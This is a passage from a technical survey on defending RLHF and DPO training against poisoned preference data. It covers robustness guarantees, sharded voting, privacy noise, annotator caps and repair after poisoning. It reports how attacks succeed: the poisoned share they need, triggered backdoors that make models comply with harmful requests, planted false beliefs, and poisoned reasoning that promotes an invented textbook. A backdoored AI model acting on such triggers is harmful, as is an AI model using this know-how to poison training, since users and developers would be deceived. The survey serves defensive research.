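A more direct check is to ask new annotators whom the attacker is unlikely to control. If 30% of the population really prefers B, the chance that 20 new annotators all choose A is 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%, so if they all do, the original dissent was probably not sincere. If only 3% of people hold a view, however, there is a 54% chance that none of the 20 shares it. The developer would need about 100 new annotators for a 95% chance of finding even one who does, and would have to recruit them from a population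 that includes the minority.

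## What does a guarantee against poisoning cost?

Asking new annotators helps because it brings in evidence from outside the dataset. The labels alone limit what any method can find out. Suppose an attacker supplies 5% of the labels on a comparison, and 52.5% of all the labels favour A. The developer can't tell from these labels whether the honest annotators are evenly split or lean towards A. They are evenly split if the attacker's labels all favour A, because 0.95 × 50% + 5% is 52.5%. If the attacker's labels all favour B, 55.3% of the honest annotators prefer A, because 0.95 × 55.3% is also 52.5%.

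In general, let $p$ be the honest preference for A, $\varepsilon$ the attacker's share of the labels, and $a$ the fraction of the attacker's labels that favour A. The observed share is $q = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon a$, so

$$p = \frac{q - \varepsilon a}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Since $a$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the possible values of $p$ cover a range of width $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, unless the limits of 0% or 100% shorten it. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the width is 5.3 percentage points. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, which can be wrong by up to 2.6 points.

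More data from the same source doesn't narrow the range, because the attacker still supplies 5% of the larger dataset. Going from 1,000 labels to a million reduces the random error in the observed share from about 1.6 points to 0.05, but the 5.3 points remain.

The range is wider if the attacker can read the honest labels and choose which to flip. Flipping 5% of the labels can turn a true 57.5% or 47.5% into the observed 52.5%, a range of $2\varepsilon$, or 10 points. Concentrating the attack on one question widens the range further. An attacker with 100 labels in a dataset of 100,000 controls only 0.1% of it, but if all 100 concern a question with 200 honest labels, $\varepsilon$ for that question is a third and the range is 50 points wide.

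A guarantee can therefore limit how far the learned preference is from the honest one, but it can't ensure that they match. Enforcing that limit usually reduces the model's utility, even if no one attacks.

### Choosing the policy with the best worst case

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal and colleagues study an attacker who reads the whole dataset and then changes the responses or labels in up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs. Their learner is offline, so it has a fixed dataset and can't collect more comparisons. They assume rewards are weighted sums of $d$ known features.

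The method first estimates the rewards robustly. Because the attacker can also alter responses, it filters out pairs with extreme features. It then fits a reward model, drops the fraction $\varepsilon$ of pairs that fit worst, and refits until the fit stops improving. Next, it keeps every reward model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. Finally, it searches for the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these models.

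The guarantee limits how much reward the resulting policy loses compared with a target policy, such as the best one. The limit depends on which kinds of comparisons the honest data covers. The table shows only the part of this limit that depends on $\varepsilon$, for datasets large enough that random error is negligible.

| What the data must cover | Loss grows with | Value at ε = 1% | Value at ε = 0.01% |
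| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every direction in which responses can differ | Nearly $\varepsilon$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The target policy's average features | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| The directions in which the target policy differs from a policy that produced the data | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Coverage matters because when only a few honest pairs determine a reward, an attacker can change it with a few poisoned ones. When the data covers every direction, the method can use the best estimate instead of a set of plausible models. Full coverage is a strong assumption for language, where responses can differ in so many ways.

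Choosing for the worst case lowers utility when the data is clean. Suppose many comparisons show that answers in style A are better than the reference policy's by between 0.8 and 1.2, and a few show that answers in style B are better by between 0.5 and 2.5. The cautious choice is A, because its worst case is higher. If nobody has poisoned the data and the true values are 1.0 for A and 1.5 for B, choosing A gives up 0.5. Dropping the comparisons that fit worst lowers utility further, because some of them come from people who honestly disagree with the majority.

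For a realistic number of features, the proof requires so much caution that the model may learn nothing. A reward model stays in the set if its average log-likelihood is within

$$\zeta = 6\varepsilon H\sqrt{d} + \frac{2d}{N}\ln\frac{HN}{\delta}$$

of the best fit. $N$ is the number of pairs, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and $H$ is the number of steps in a response, which is 1 if the developer treats each answer as a single choice. The second term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the first doesn't.

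With the 384 features from Yang and colleagues' experiments and an $\varepsilon$ of 1%, the first term alone is 1.18. A model that gives every response the same reward has an average log-likelihood of $\ln 0.5$, or −0.69. No model can score above zero, so this one trails the best model by at most 0.69 and is always in the set. Under it, no policy is better than the reference policy, so a developer who optimizes for the worst case has no reason to move away from the reference policy. The same happens at any $\varepsilon$ above about 0.6%. A smaller set would let the model learn, but the proof wouldn't cover it.

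This calculation shows how loose the proof's constants are, not how the method would perform in practice. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a large grid world and left language models to future work.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, get better limits for an attacker who can change only labels. Their limit grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or with $\varepsilon$ when the data covers every direction, compared with $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ for Mandal and colleagues. Their analysis also applies to DPO. Their estimator corresponds to rDPO, the loss that corrects for random flips, so rDPO has a worst-case guarantee too. But the part of the error caused by the attacker doesn't disappear as the dataset grows, and despite the guarantee, rDPO ended almost four times as far from the clean-trained model as plain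 DPO did under Yang and colleagues' targeted attack.

Their limits also contain a factor of $2 + e^B + e^{-B}$, where $B$ is the largest reward gap that the model allows. This factor is 4 when $B$ is 0 and about 22 when $B$ is 3. It grows because labels that mostly agree give little information about the size of a preference. In the opening example, with an attacker controlling 5% of the labels, the reward gap could be anywhere from 0 to 0.21. If 95% of the labels favoured A instead, the same attacker would leave a range from 2.9 to infinity. Zhou and colleagues found that an error in Mandal and colleagues' original proof had hidden this factor.

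The guarantee for a cautious version of RLHF requires data that covers only the policy it is compared with, while DPO's requires data that covers every policy training could produce, because DPO doesn't track which rewards are uncertain. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends guarantees of this kind beyond linear models, but again only for corrupted labels.

### How far can poisoned pairs move the model?

A guarantee can state how much poisoned data an attacker would need, rather than limit the damage from a given attack. Nika and colleagues study attackers who add preference pairs to push a model to a chosen target policy. For both training methods, they prove upper bounds on the number of pairs needed by constructing an attack and counting its pairs. An upper bound shows how many pairs are enough. Only a lower bound protects the developer, because it shows that no attack with fewer pairs can succeed,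 and they prove one only for DPO.

For RLHF, the constructed attack needs more pairs when $\beta$, the penalty for leaving the reference policy, is larger. Part of that number grows with the square of $\beta$, and another part grows in proportion to the size of the honest dataset. A different attack might need fewer pairs.

The lower bound for DPO depends on a second penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$, the same kind that Yang and colleagues use in regularised DPO. At the end of training, the pull of the pairs must balance the penalty. If the loss is a sum over $n$ pairs with margins $m_i$, this means that

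$$\lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,\sigma(-m_i) \le 0.278\,n$$

because $m\sigma(-m)$ is never larger than 0.278, its value at a margin of about 1.28. Moving the weights a distance $r$ from the reference policy therefore takes at least $\lambda r^2/0.278$ pairs. To find how many of these the attacker must add, Nika and colleagues subtract all the honest pairs, since those might happen to favour the target too.

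With a large honest dataset, the lower bound can be zero or negative, and then it gives no protection. Their finding that DPO stays closer to the reference policy than RLHF comes from comparing this bound with the upper bound for RLHF, so it too requires a distant target or a small honest dataset.

If the loss is an average instead of a sum, the distance is at most $\sqrt{0.278/\lambda}$ by the same argument, no matter how many pairs an attacker flips or adds. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, $\lambda$ was 0.001, so the weights could move at most 16.7 units from the reference policy. Plain DPO on clean data moves them about 20 units. The penalty that provides the guarantee therefore also prevents the model from learning everything in the honest data, which helps explain why regularised DPO had a candidate-set KL of 0.069 without an attack. An attacker can still move the model anywhere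 within those 16.7 units, including in the opposite direction from the honest preferences.

For label flips, Yang and colleagues offer certificates that don't change training. Each is a calculation proving that K flips can't make a log-linear DPO model reach a given target policy. Let $g$ be the length of the gradient of the clean loss, summed over all pairs, at the target. The attacker has to cancel this gradient, and each flip can shift it by at most $2\beta$, so the attack takes at least $g/(2\beta)$ flips.

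A stronger certificate accounts for the directions of the shifts. If each has a length of at most $B$, and the cosine similarity between any two is at most $\mu$, then K flips can't succeed when

$$g^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big)$$

For example, let $g = 30$ and $B = 1$. If the shifts can all point the same way ($\mu = 1$), the certificate rules out attacks of up to 29 flips. It rules out up to 90 flips at $\mu = 0.1$, and up to 899 if all the shifts are at right angles to each other. Both certificates become slightly weaker if the attacker accepts an approximate match.

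But a single pair of duplicates raises $\mu$ to 1, and the safety dataset that Wu and colleagues attacked repeats many prompts and responses. The calculation also requires untampered labels, so it suits a developer who trusts a dataset now and wants to know how many later flips it could withstand. It covers one target policy at a time, and a slightly different policy might be just as harmful. Failing the test doesn't prove that an attack exists.

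### Removing the incentive to lie

Some annotators misreport their preferences because it gets them a model they like better. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof version of RLHF with $k$ annotators can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable average reward, or a tenth with ten annotators.

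They assume that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the comparisons are fixed in advance, and that annotators care only about the reward they get from the final policy. The aim is to maximise the average reward across annotators. More data doesn't help, because the loss comes from combining the preferences rather than from estimating them.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. Suppose the rule follows Ana, who values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99, while the other nine annotators value A at 0 and B at 1. The rule picks A, with an average reward of 0.1, although B would give almost 1. A rule limited to two options does just as badly if nobody likes either of them.

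Ignoring the problem can also reduce utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under one existing method, a single annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. Their alternative leaves a small incentive to lie. It estimates each annotator's reward weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and then chooses the policy that performs best in the worst case, given the uncertainty in the estimates. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each annotator labels more pairs, in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ features and $n$ pairs per annotator.

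This works only if the policy can adjust each feature independently, which is doubtful for language. For instance, a longer answer usually contains more detail.

The median also loses utility when every annotator is honest. If 70 annotators give a feature a weight of 0 and 30 give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.3, but the median is 0 and the minority's preference disappears. Even if all the annotators have identical preferences, the method's upper bound on lost reward grows with $k\sqrt{d/n}$. Pooling their labels would give $kn$ pairs and a bound that grows with $\sqrt{d/(kn)}$. For 100 annotators, the first expression is 1,000 times the second. Because these are upper bounds, the real difference in lost reward may be much smaller.

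*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) likewise treats strict strategyproofness as too restrictive and only limits how much a group can gain by misreporting.

Poisoners differ from strategic annotators. A strategic annotator has a real preference about the model and will report it honestly if lying brings no benefit. An attacker may want the model to do harm, and a strategyproof rule only removes the reason to disguise that aim. A rule that counts just one person's preferences can be strategyproof, and if that person is the attacker, the rule follows the attacker on every question. Having many annotators also offers little protection if one person controls many of the accounts, since a median resists fake accounts only while they are a minority. And a poisoner can choose each label for its effect, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that even dishonest labels follow a consistent set of reward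 weights.

### Training separate models and letting them vote

A developer can get a guarantee against any kind of poisoned pair by dividing the data into separate parts, called shards, and training a model on each. One poisoned pair can then affect only one model. When the models vote, each poisoned pair can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so K poisoned pairs cannot change the result if the winner leads by at least $2K+1$ votes. *COPA* (2022) applied this idea to offline reinforcement learning.

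In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split the HH-RLHF preference dataset into 20 shards and used DPO to train a model on each. The 20 models write an answer together by voting on every token (a word or part of a word). Even a unanimous vote can withstand at most nine altered pairs, because ten altered pairs, each in a different shard, could change ten votes and produce a tie.

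The table shows how much of an answer they could certify on average. The first three columns cover any change to the answer, using a version with a run-off vote. The last two cover a specific harmful response and give the number of tokens for which the attacker couldn't make the models continue it, even after the models had begun it.

| Model | First token can't change, 9 altered pairs | Tokens that can't change, 1 altered pair | Tokens that can't change, 9 altered pairs | Harmful response blocked, 1 altered pair | Harmful response blocked, 9 altered pairs |
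| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | 62% of prompts | 8.1 | 0.8 | 20.8 tokens | 9.2 tokens |
| Gemma2-2B | 42% of prompts | 8.3 | 0.8 | 20.5 tokens | 8.2 tokens |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 54% of prompts | 8.0 | 1.3 | 25.4 tokens | 8.6 tokens |

Nine pairs are less than 0.01% of the dataset, and even one altered pair leaves most of a typical answer without a certificate. The guarantee is stronger if an attacker must succeed on many prompts with the same budget. Across batches of 100 prompts, the certified length against harmful responses stayed above 21 tokens with nine altered pairs.

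In practice, voting protected the models against far more poison than the certificates cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data using the *PoisonBench* attack that makes a model mention a chosen name when a trigger phrase appears. In the most successful case, voting cut the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%, and the rate stayed below 6% in every other case.

That result may partly reflect weaker training. To keep the total computation equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps but each of the 20 models for only 250. Every shard was still about 10% poison because the poison was spread evenly, so the models may have resisted it only because they learned less from all their data, including the honest pairs. Ghitu and Wicker didn't compare the quality of the answers, so we can't tell from their experiment whether this happened. They did find that later parts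 of answers were easier to certify because the models tended to use stock phrases and refusals there, and that having less data per shard made this more common.

The computation needed to run the models is easier to measure. Every model must make a prediction for each token. In a separate experiment on choosing software tools, which used no preference data, 500 models took 150 seconds to produce a response on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running the models in parallel on more hardware can shorten the wait, but it doesn't reduce the total computation.

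*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that if a model needs $n$ clean examples to learn something, splitting a dataset of $N$ examples can protect it against a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to $N/n$. Rare preferences therefore get the least protection. To withstand the roughly 90 flips in Wu and colleagues' attack, the dataset would have to be split into at least 181 shards. If their 30,000 pairs included 300 about unusual refusals, each shard would have fewer than two on average, and most of the models trained on these shards might never learn when to refuse.

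### Limiting the influence of each label with noise

Differential privacy, the property behind ALIBI, also gives a formal guarantee. If training has privacy level $\eta$, changing one label can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\eta}$, and changing K labels by at most $e^{K\eta}$.

This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of flips grows. With $\eta = 1$ and 90 flips, the factor is more than $10^{39}$, so the guarantee rules out no outcome. This is consistent with ALIBI's failure against the attack on a safety reward model.

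Keeping the factor below 2 for 90 flips would require an $\eta$ of about 0.0077. One way to achieve this is randomised response, which flips each label with probability $1/(e^{\eta}+1)$ before training and then corrects for the average effect. At that privacy level, it would flip 49.8% of the labels. By Zhou and colleagues' formula, the random error grows by a factor of

$$c = \frac{e^{\eta}+1}{e^{\eta}-1}$$

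which is about 260 here. The developer would need about 67,000 times as many pairs to get back to the original accuracy. Adding noise during training instead of to each label can cost much less, but the guarantee still weakens with every additional flip.

Noise can even help an attacker who acts after it has been added, for example by altering the stored labels. At $\eta = 1$, $c$ is 2.2, and correcting for the noise also multiplies the attacker's part of Zhou and colleagues' error limit by 2.2. An attacker who changes labels before the noise is added gets no such advantage. In both cases, honest training needs 4.7 times as many pairs to reach the same random error.

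*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results comparable to ordinary DPO on several benchmarks under a strict privacy limit, so private training doesn't have to ruin a model's utility. But its guarantee covers only individual records, and an annotator who contributes 500 pairs can change 500 of them. The paper leaves person-level protection to future work.

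## Can collection and training be arranged so that less filtering is needed?

An annotator who supplies 500 preference pairs can poison all 500, so developers can weaken an attack by capping how many pairs each annotator supplies. This doesn't require them to recognise any poisoned pairs, and neither do several other choices about who labels what, which data each model learns from, and how training works. These choices add expense, reduce coverage or lower answer quality, but researchers have measured the protection far more often than these drawbacks.

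### Limiting what each annotator can do

Wu and colleagues point out that fake accounts, bribes and malware all take resources, so capping each account's share of the labels limits how much data an attacker can poison with given resources. Suppose 70 people label a dataset in equal shares. Any four of them control 5.7% of it, more than the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed for a triggered attack to survive RLHF. The developer would need at least 1,334 annotators to hold any four accounts to 0.3%, a share that was enough to corrupt a safety reward model.

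Capping the number of labels each person can contribute means recruiting and training more people, which is expensive. Each person also gets less practice and leaves fewer labels from which to judge their reliability. The cap is useless if one person can open a hundred accounts, so the developer also has to check identities.

Assigning pairs at random is cheaper and may matter more. The most efficient label-flipping attacks depend on choosing which pairs to flip, and random assignment prevents annotators from choosing. In the earlier example, an attacker had to flip 21 of 100 comparisons on one question to overturn a 70–30 preference. Four malicious annotators out of 70 would receive about six of those comparisons on average, and would honestly have favoured A in about four. If they chose B in all six, A would still lead by about 66 to 34. The main exception is specialist work, because if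 only five doctors label the medical questions, each controls a fifth of the answers.

Random assignment also fails if annotators write their own prompts. In the data that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, the same person wrote the prompt and ranked the two responses, so an attacker could plant a trigger word and reward the harmful answer. They suggest giving the two jobs to different people. With four attackers among 70 annotators, an attacker's prompt would reach another attacker only 3 times in 69, and the share of pairs that attackers fully control would fall from 5.7% to about 0.25%. Honest annotators would label the other prompts containing the trigger, which should teach the model to ignore it. Nobody appears to have tested this on a trained model. Splitting the jobs would also require a second person to read every conversation.

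### Several labels for each comparison

A developer can also ask several people to label each pair and keep the majority's choice, but a fixed budget then covers fewer distinct pairs. The table covers a hypothetical case with 30,000 labels, random assignment, and four attackers among 70 annotators, where 1% of the prompts are unusual requests that the model should refuse.

| Labels per pair | Distinct pairs | Pairs on which attackers hold a majority | Pairs about unusual refusals |
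| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30,000 | 1,714 (5.7%) | 300 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 73 (0.73%) | 100 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 4 (0.07%) | 60 |

The third column overstates the benefit of voting, because attackers don't need a majority where honest annotators disagree. Suppose 70% of honest annotators prefer A. Three honest votes produce a majority for A 78% of the time. If one of the three voters always picks B, A wins only when both honest voters choose it, which happens 49% of the time. Over many comparisons on the same question, attackers need the same share of the annotators to reverse the preference with or without voting. Once they exceed 28.6%, fewer than half of the individual votes favour A, so a majority of three will usually favour B.

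Voting also distorts honest preferences, much as consensus filters do. It turns a 70% preference into a 78% one, which raises the reward gap from 0.85 to 1.29. The developer can avoid this by training on all three labels separately, but then the attackers' labels again make up 5.7% of the data.

Taking the majority of three labels also loses information. When people are almost evenly split, a one-percentage-point change in the share who prefer A changes the chance that the majority chooses A by 1.5 points. The majority label therefore carries 2.25 (1.5²) times as much information as a single label, but it takes three labels to produce. Using those labels on different pairs would also give the model data on three comparisons instead of one.

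It probably makes more sense to buy extra labels only where a few poisoned pairs could do serious damage. Two more labels for each of the 300 pairs about unusual refusals would use 600 labels, or 2% of the budget, and the developer would keep nearly all the other pairs.

### Separate data for the two models

In many RLHF pipelines, the language model first learns to imitate the preferred responses in a dataset, and the reward model learns from the comparisons in the same dataset. An attacker who poisons this dataset can make the language model produce the text they want and make the reward model score that text highly.

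Baumgärtner and colleagues tested their injected pairs in this process on an 11-billion-parameter language model. After the imitation stage, they ran three rounds in which the language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the poisoned reward model picked the best, and the language model trained on the picked answers. The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment, where success meant that the mentions the attacker wanted became more common and ended up in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. On one dataset, favourable mentions of Pfizer rose from 12% after imitation to 73% after one round and 99.9% after two.

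Both kinds of poisoning mattered. The attack succeeded whenever the language model, after imitation, already made the mention the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its answers. With one exception, success also required a reward model that ranked the attacker's responses above the annotators' preferred ones at least 82.8% of the time. A strongly poisoned reward model wasn't enough by itself, because it can only reward what the language model writes. In the Reddit data, one reward model favoured positive mentions of Coca-Cola 94% of the time, but the share of the language model's answers containing them rose only from 3% to 6%.

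Baumgärtner and colleagues tested the effect of separate data by using a reward model trained on clean data to choose among the poisoned language model's answers. It selected few answers containing the mention the attacker wanted after the imitation stage or the first round, and selected more only once most of the answers contained it. They conclude that developers should get the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least use different sources for the reward model and the language model.

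This was a simulation. They didn't train the language model on the clean reward model's choices, so we don't know how well the attack would have worked or how good the resulting answers would have been. A developer with only one dataset would have to buy another or split it. If a reward model's random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, as in the simple models described earlier, halving the data would increase that error by roughly 41%.

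### DPO or PPO

The early evidence that RLHF resists poison better than DPO came from an uneven comparison. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study discussed earlier, compared poisoned pairs chosen for their effect with pairs chosen mostly at random.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). They picked the poisoned pairs at random for both methods, used newer models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and counted how often a trigger phrase made the model comply with harmful requests. The table shows attacks on the preference data alone.

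| Study | Training method | Poisoned share | Selection | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO | 5% | Random | Attack works |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | 0.5% | Chosen for effect | Attack works |
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO | 1.5% | Random | 92.8% success |
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO | 2% | Random | 100% success |
| Sanderson and colleagues | PPO | 5% | Random | Almost no success |

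PPO's advantage therefore holds however the attacker selects the pairs, but it depends on the rest of the pipeline. When Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples that the model was trained to imitate before PPO (about 90 examples), the attack succeeded on the larger models, although the smallest still resisted. Neither attack worked alone. The likely reason is that PPO can reinforce only answers that the model writes, which also limited the Coca-Cola attack. The poisoned examples taught the language model to write harmful answers after the trigger, and the poisoned reward model could then reward them.

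With DPO, the attack needed less poisoned data when the earlier stage was poisoned too. It succeeded 100% of the time with 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs poisoned. Keeping the two datasets separate therefore protects the developer only if the same attacker can't reach both, and a developer who tests each stage separately may find nothing alarming in either.

The way a developer runs PPO also affects the risk. Rando and Tramèr found that 3% poison was enough if PPO went through the data twice, or if the attacker targeted one harmful topic. They also assumed that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts during reinforcement learning. If the prompts came from another source, the trigger might never appear at this stage, but they didn't test that.

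PPO is harder to run because the developer has to train and operate a second model. Rando and Tramèr also describe the process as brittle, since poor settings can produce a model that writes badly formatted or useless text. The attack experiments measure harmful compliance, so they don't show which method gives better answers when the data is clean.

### Other losses, other models and the defences in *PoisonBench*

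Fu and colleagues compared DPO with four alternatives on Llama-2-7B, using a triggered attack that made answers less helpful or less harmless. IPO resisted it best. Its loss on one pair is

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is DPO's margin before multiplication by $\beta$, and $\tau$ is a setting the developer chooses. Training stops pushing a pair once $h$ reaches $1/(2\tau)$, whereas DPO keeps widening the margin. Like TPO's label component, this caps the model's confidence but not the pull of a label that contradicts it, which under IPO grows with the size of the disagreement.

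| Method | Average drop in score with the trigger | Average change in score without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| IPO | 22.7 | 11.6 |
| rDPO | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 4.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 | 4.6 |

Compared with DPO, IPO reduced the trigger's effect by about a quarter, but poisoning changed the model's behaviour without the trigger almost twice as much. For helpfulness, the untriggered score moved by 21 points under IPO and 12 under DPO. A developer would be more likely to notice the attack, but ordinary users would be more exposed to it. SimPO, which uses no reference policy and adjusts for response length, did slightly better than DPO on both measures. The scores compare each poisoned model with a clean one, so they don't show how much utility a developer would lose by using IPO or SimPO on unpoisoned data.

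Choosing a larger or smaller model isn't a dependable defence either. In the attack that inserted a chosen name, average success rose from 8 percentage points on the Qwen-2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, it fell from 2.3 points at 6 billion parameters to 0.7 at 9 billion. Rando and Tramèr saw no clear difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

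Fu and colleagues also tried two defences on attacks that lowered the quality of answers. A safety filter on the model's output made almost no difference, probably because less helpful or less truthful answers don't meet the filter's definition of unsafe. Keeping only the 10% of pairs with the best instruction-following scores worked much better. On Llama-3-8B, it cut the drop in helpfulness from 48.0 points to 8.4.

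That defence throws away nine-tenths of the data. Without the trigger, the reported scores stayed within 0.1 points of a clean model's, which may mean that little utility was lost. But that conclusion depends on whether the clean model was trained on all the data or on the same tenth, and four average scores could hide worse performance on rare subjects.

### Learning from users' votes

Caps and random assignment are hard to apply to a public chatbot, where anyone can open an account, choose a prompt and vote on the answer. Hillel and colleagues simulated attackers who could do only those things. They trained a language model, Zephyr-7B, on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. They mainly used KTO, a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad.

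The model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. The rate at which it chose fake financial news rose from 34% to 81%. Its scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

Adding honest feedback didn't help much, because most of it was about other subjects. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time.

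The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it stated the false claim in only 16% of its answers. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of solutions with just 200 poisoned examples, perhaps because the model already knew how to write it. Switching from KTO to DPO reduced the effect on multiple-choice questions to about 11%. The difference looks large and suggests that DPO isn't always the weaker choice, although Hillel and colleagues call the two results comparable.

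Giving user votes less weight than labels from paid annotators can change which side wins only on questions the annotators have labelled. Suppose an attacker casts 100 votes on one question, honest users cast 50 against, and 30 annotator labels agree with the honest users. If votes and labels count equally, the attacker wins by 100 to 80. If each vote counts for a tenth of a label, the attacker loses by 10 to 35. But if no annotator has labelled the question, the attacker leads by two to one at any weight, and discounting only makes the model learn less from all the votes, including the honest ones.

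The resulting loss of utility is unknown, since Hillel and colleagues measured the attack but not the value of the votes. The loss would probably fall on subjects that users ask about and annotators don't, which are also where discounting protects least. Counting at most one vote per account on each subject would do more against a single busy attacker, but it would also ignore repeat votes from honest people. A developer could also use votes only to decide which prompts to send to trusted annotators. Attackers could then influence what gets labelled but not the labels, and the developer would have to pay for a comparison for every useful vote.

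### Rewards checked by rules

Some tasks don't need preference labels because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. Sanderson and colleagues describe how this works with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a rule scores each one, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

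Suppose two of eight answers are correct and each correct answer scores 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so correct answers get 1.73 and wrong ones get −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

If training uses no preference labels, nobody can poison them. This protection comes from scoring answers with a rule, so it is lost when GRPO is used with a learned reward model instead. Sanderson and colleagues also mention that if untrusted computers generate the answers, their owners can still poison the training through those answers.

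Rules can't cover every subject, because no program can check whether a refusal was reasonable, whether an explanation suits a beginner, or whether a description of a company is fair. Attackers in the studies above tried to change these qualities. Rules can still help indirectly. If they replace human labels in mathematics and coding, the developer can spend the whole labelling budget on the remaining subjects and afford the extra labels and annotators described above.

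A rule that checks only final answers can also miss poison in the reasoning. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning in 10 of 1,000 training examples and left the questions and correct answers unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on this data recommended an invented chemistry textbook in 79% of its answers about study materials. Its score on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, rose by more than 11 points, because the examples were otherwise good training data.

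### Repairing a model after poisoning

Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether later preference training on clean data would undo an attack made through poisoned supervised examples. They ran DPO on a poisoned three-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning.

| Training after the attack | Attack success | GPQA (science) | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
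| None | 60% | 32.0% | 63.8% |
| DPO, one pass | 56% | 31.3% | 61.8% |
| DPO, two passes | 51% | 30.3% | 51.2% |

The second pass lowered attack success by five points and the mathematics score by more than ten. Chaudhari and colleagues think the DPO data conflicted with the reasoning the model had learned, causing the model to lose useful and harmful patterns together. More supervised training on clean examples avoided most of the loss in mathematics but didn't repair the model, and attack success on the 14-billion-parameter version only fell from 81% to 80%.

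Clean preference training looks far more effective in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger, and DPO or PPO on clean pairs brought that rate close to zero. This is probably because their clean pairs were about refusing harmful requests, the behaviour under attack, whereas pairs about mathematics do little to stop a model from recommending a textbook.

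Even then, the attack needed less poisoned DPO data to work on a model trained on poisoned refusal examples than on a clean model, so Sanderson and colleagues say that clean training deactivates a backdoor rather than eliminating it. A clean DPO stage did give Llama-3 8B some lasting protection, and a poisoned reward model could no longer revive the earlier attack.

Repair is easiest when the developer knows what the attacker did. Fu and colleagues repaired a poisoned Llama-3-8B model that mentioned Trump in 7,397 of 8,552 answers when the trigger was present. Training it on prompts containing the trigger, paired with normal answers, reduced this to 18. Training it away from the poisoned responses reduced it to zero. A clean model mentioned him 36 times, so the second repair may have suppressed some legitimate mentions. The first method requires knowing the trigger. The second requires the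 poisoned pairs, and a developer who had those could have deleted them before training.

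## How strong should a defence be when the threat is uncertain?

A developer normally has to choose a defence before knowing whether anyone has attacked the data, how many preference pairs they changed, or what they wanted. The right strength depends on how much the defence reduces the model's utility when the data is clean, how much it helps under attack, how likely an attack is, and how much harm a successful one would do. Experiments can estimate the first two, but few studies measure both properly.

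### Four conditions for a fair test

A fair test covers clean data with the defence switched on, random noise, a targeted attack, and an attacker who knows the defence. The clean-data test needs the defence switched on because several defences become plain DPO when the developer assumes there is no attack. For example, Trim-K's 0.018 drop in performance on clean data appeared only when Yang and colleagues set K to 48,000 instead of zero.

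The table shows which conditions the main experiments in six studies cover.

| Study | Clean data, defence on | Random noise | Targeted attack | Attacker who knows the defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | For some defences | Yes | Yes | Only in the proofs |
| Wu and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Jian and Yang | In a separate experiment | Yes | Largest-gap flips, with no chosen outcome | No |
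| Fujisawa and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yeh and Li | Ordinary data | Natural errors only | No | No |
| Fu and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |

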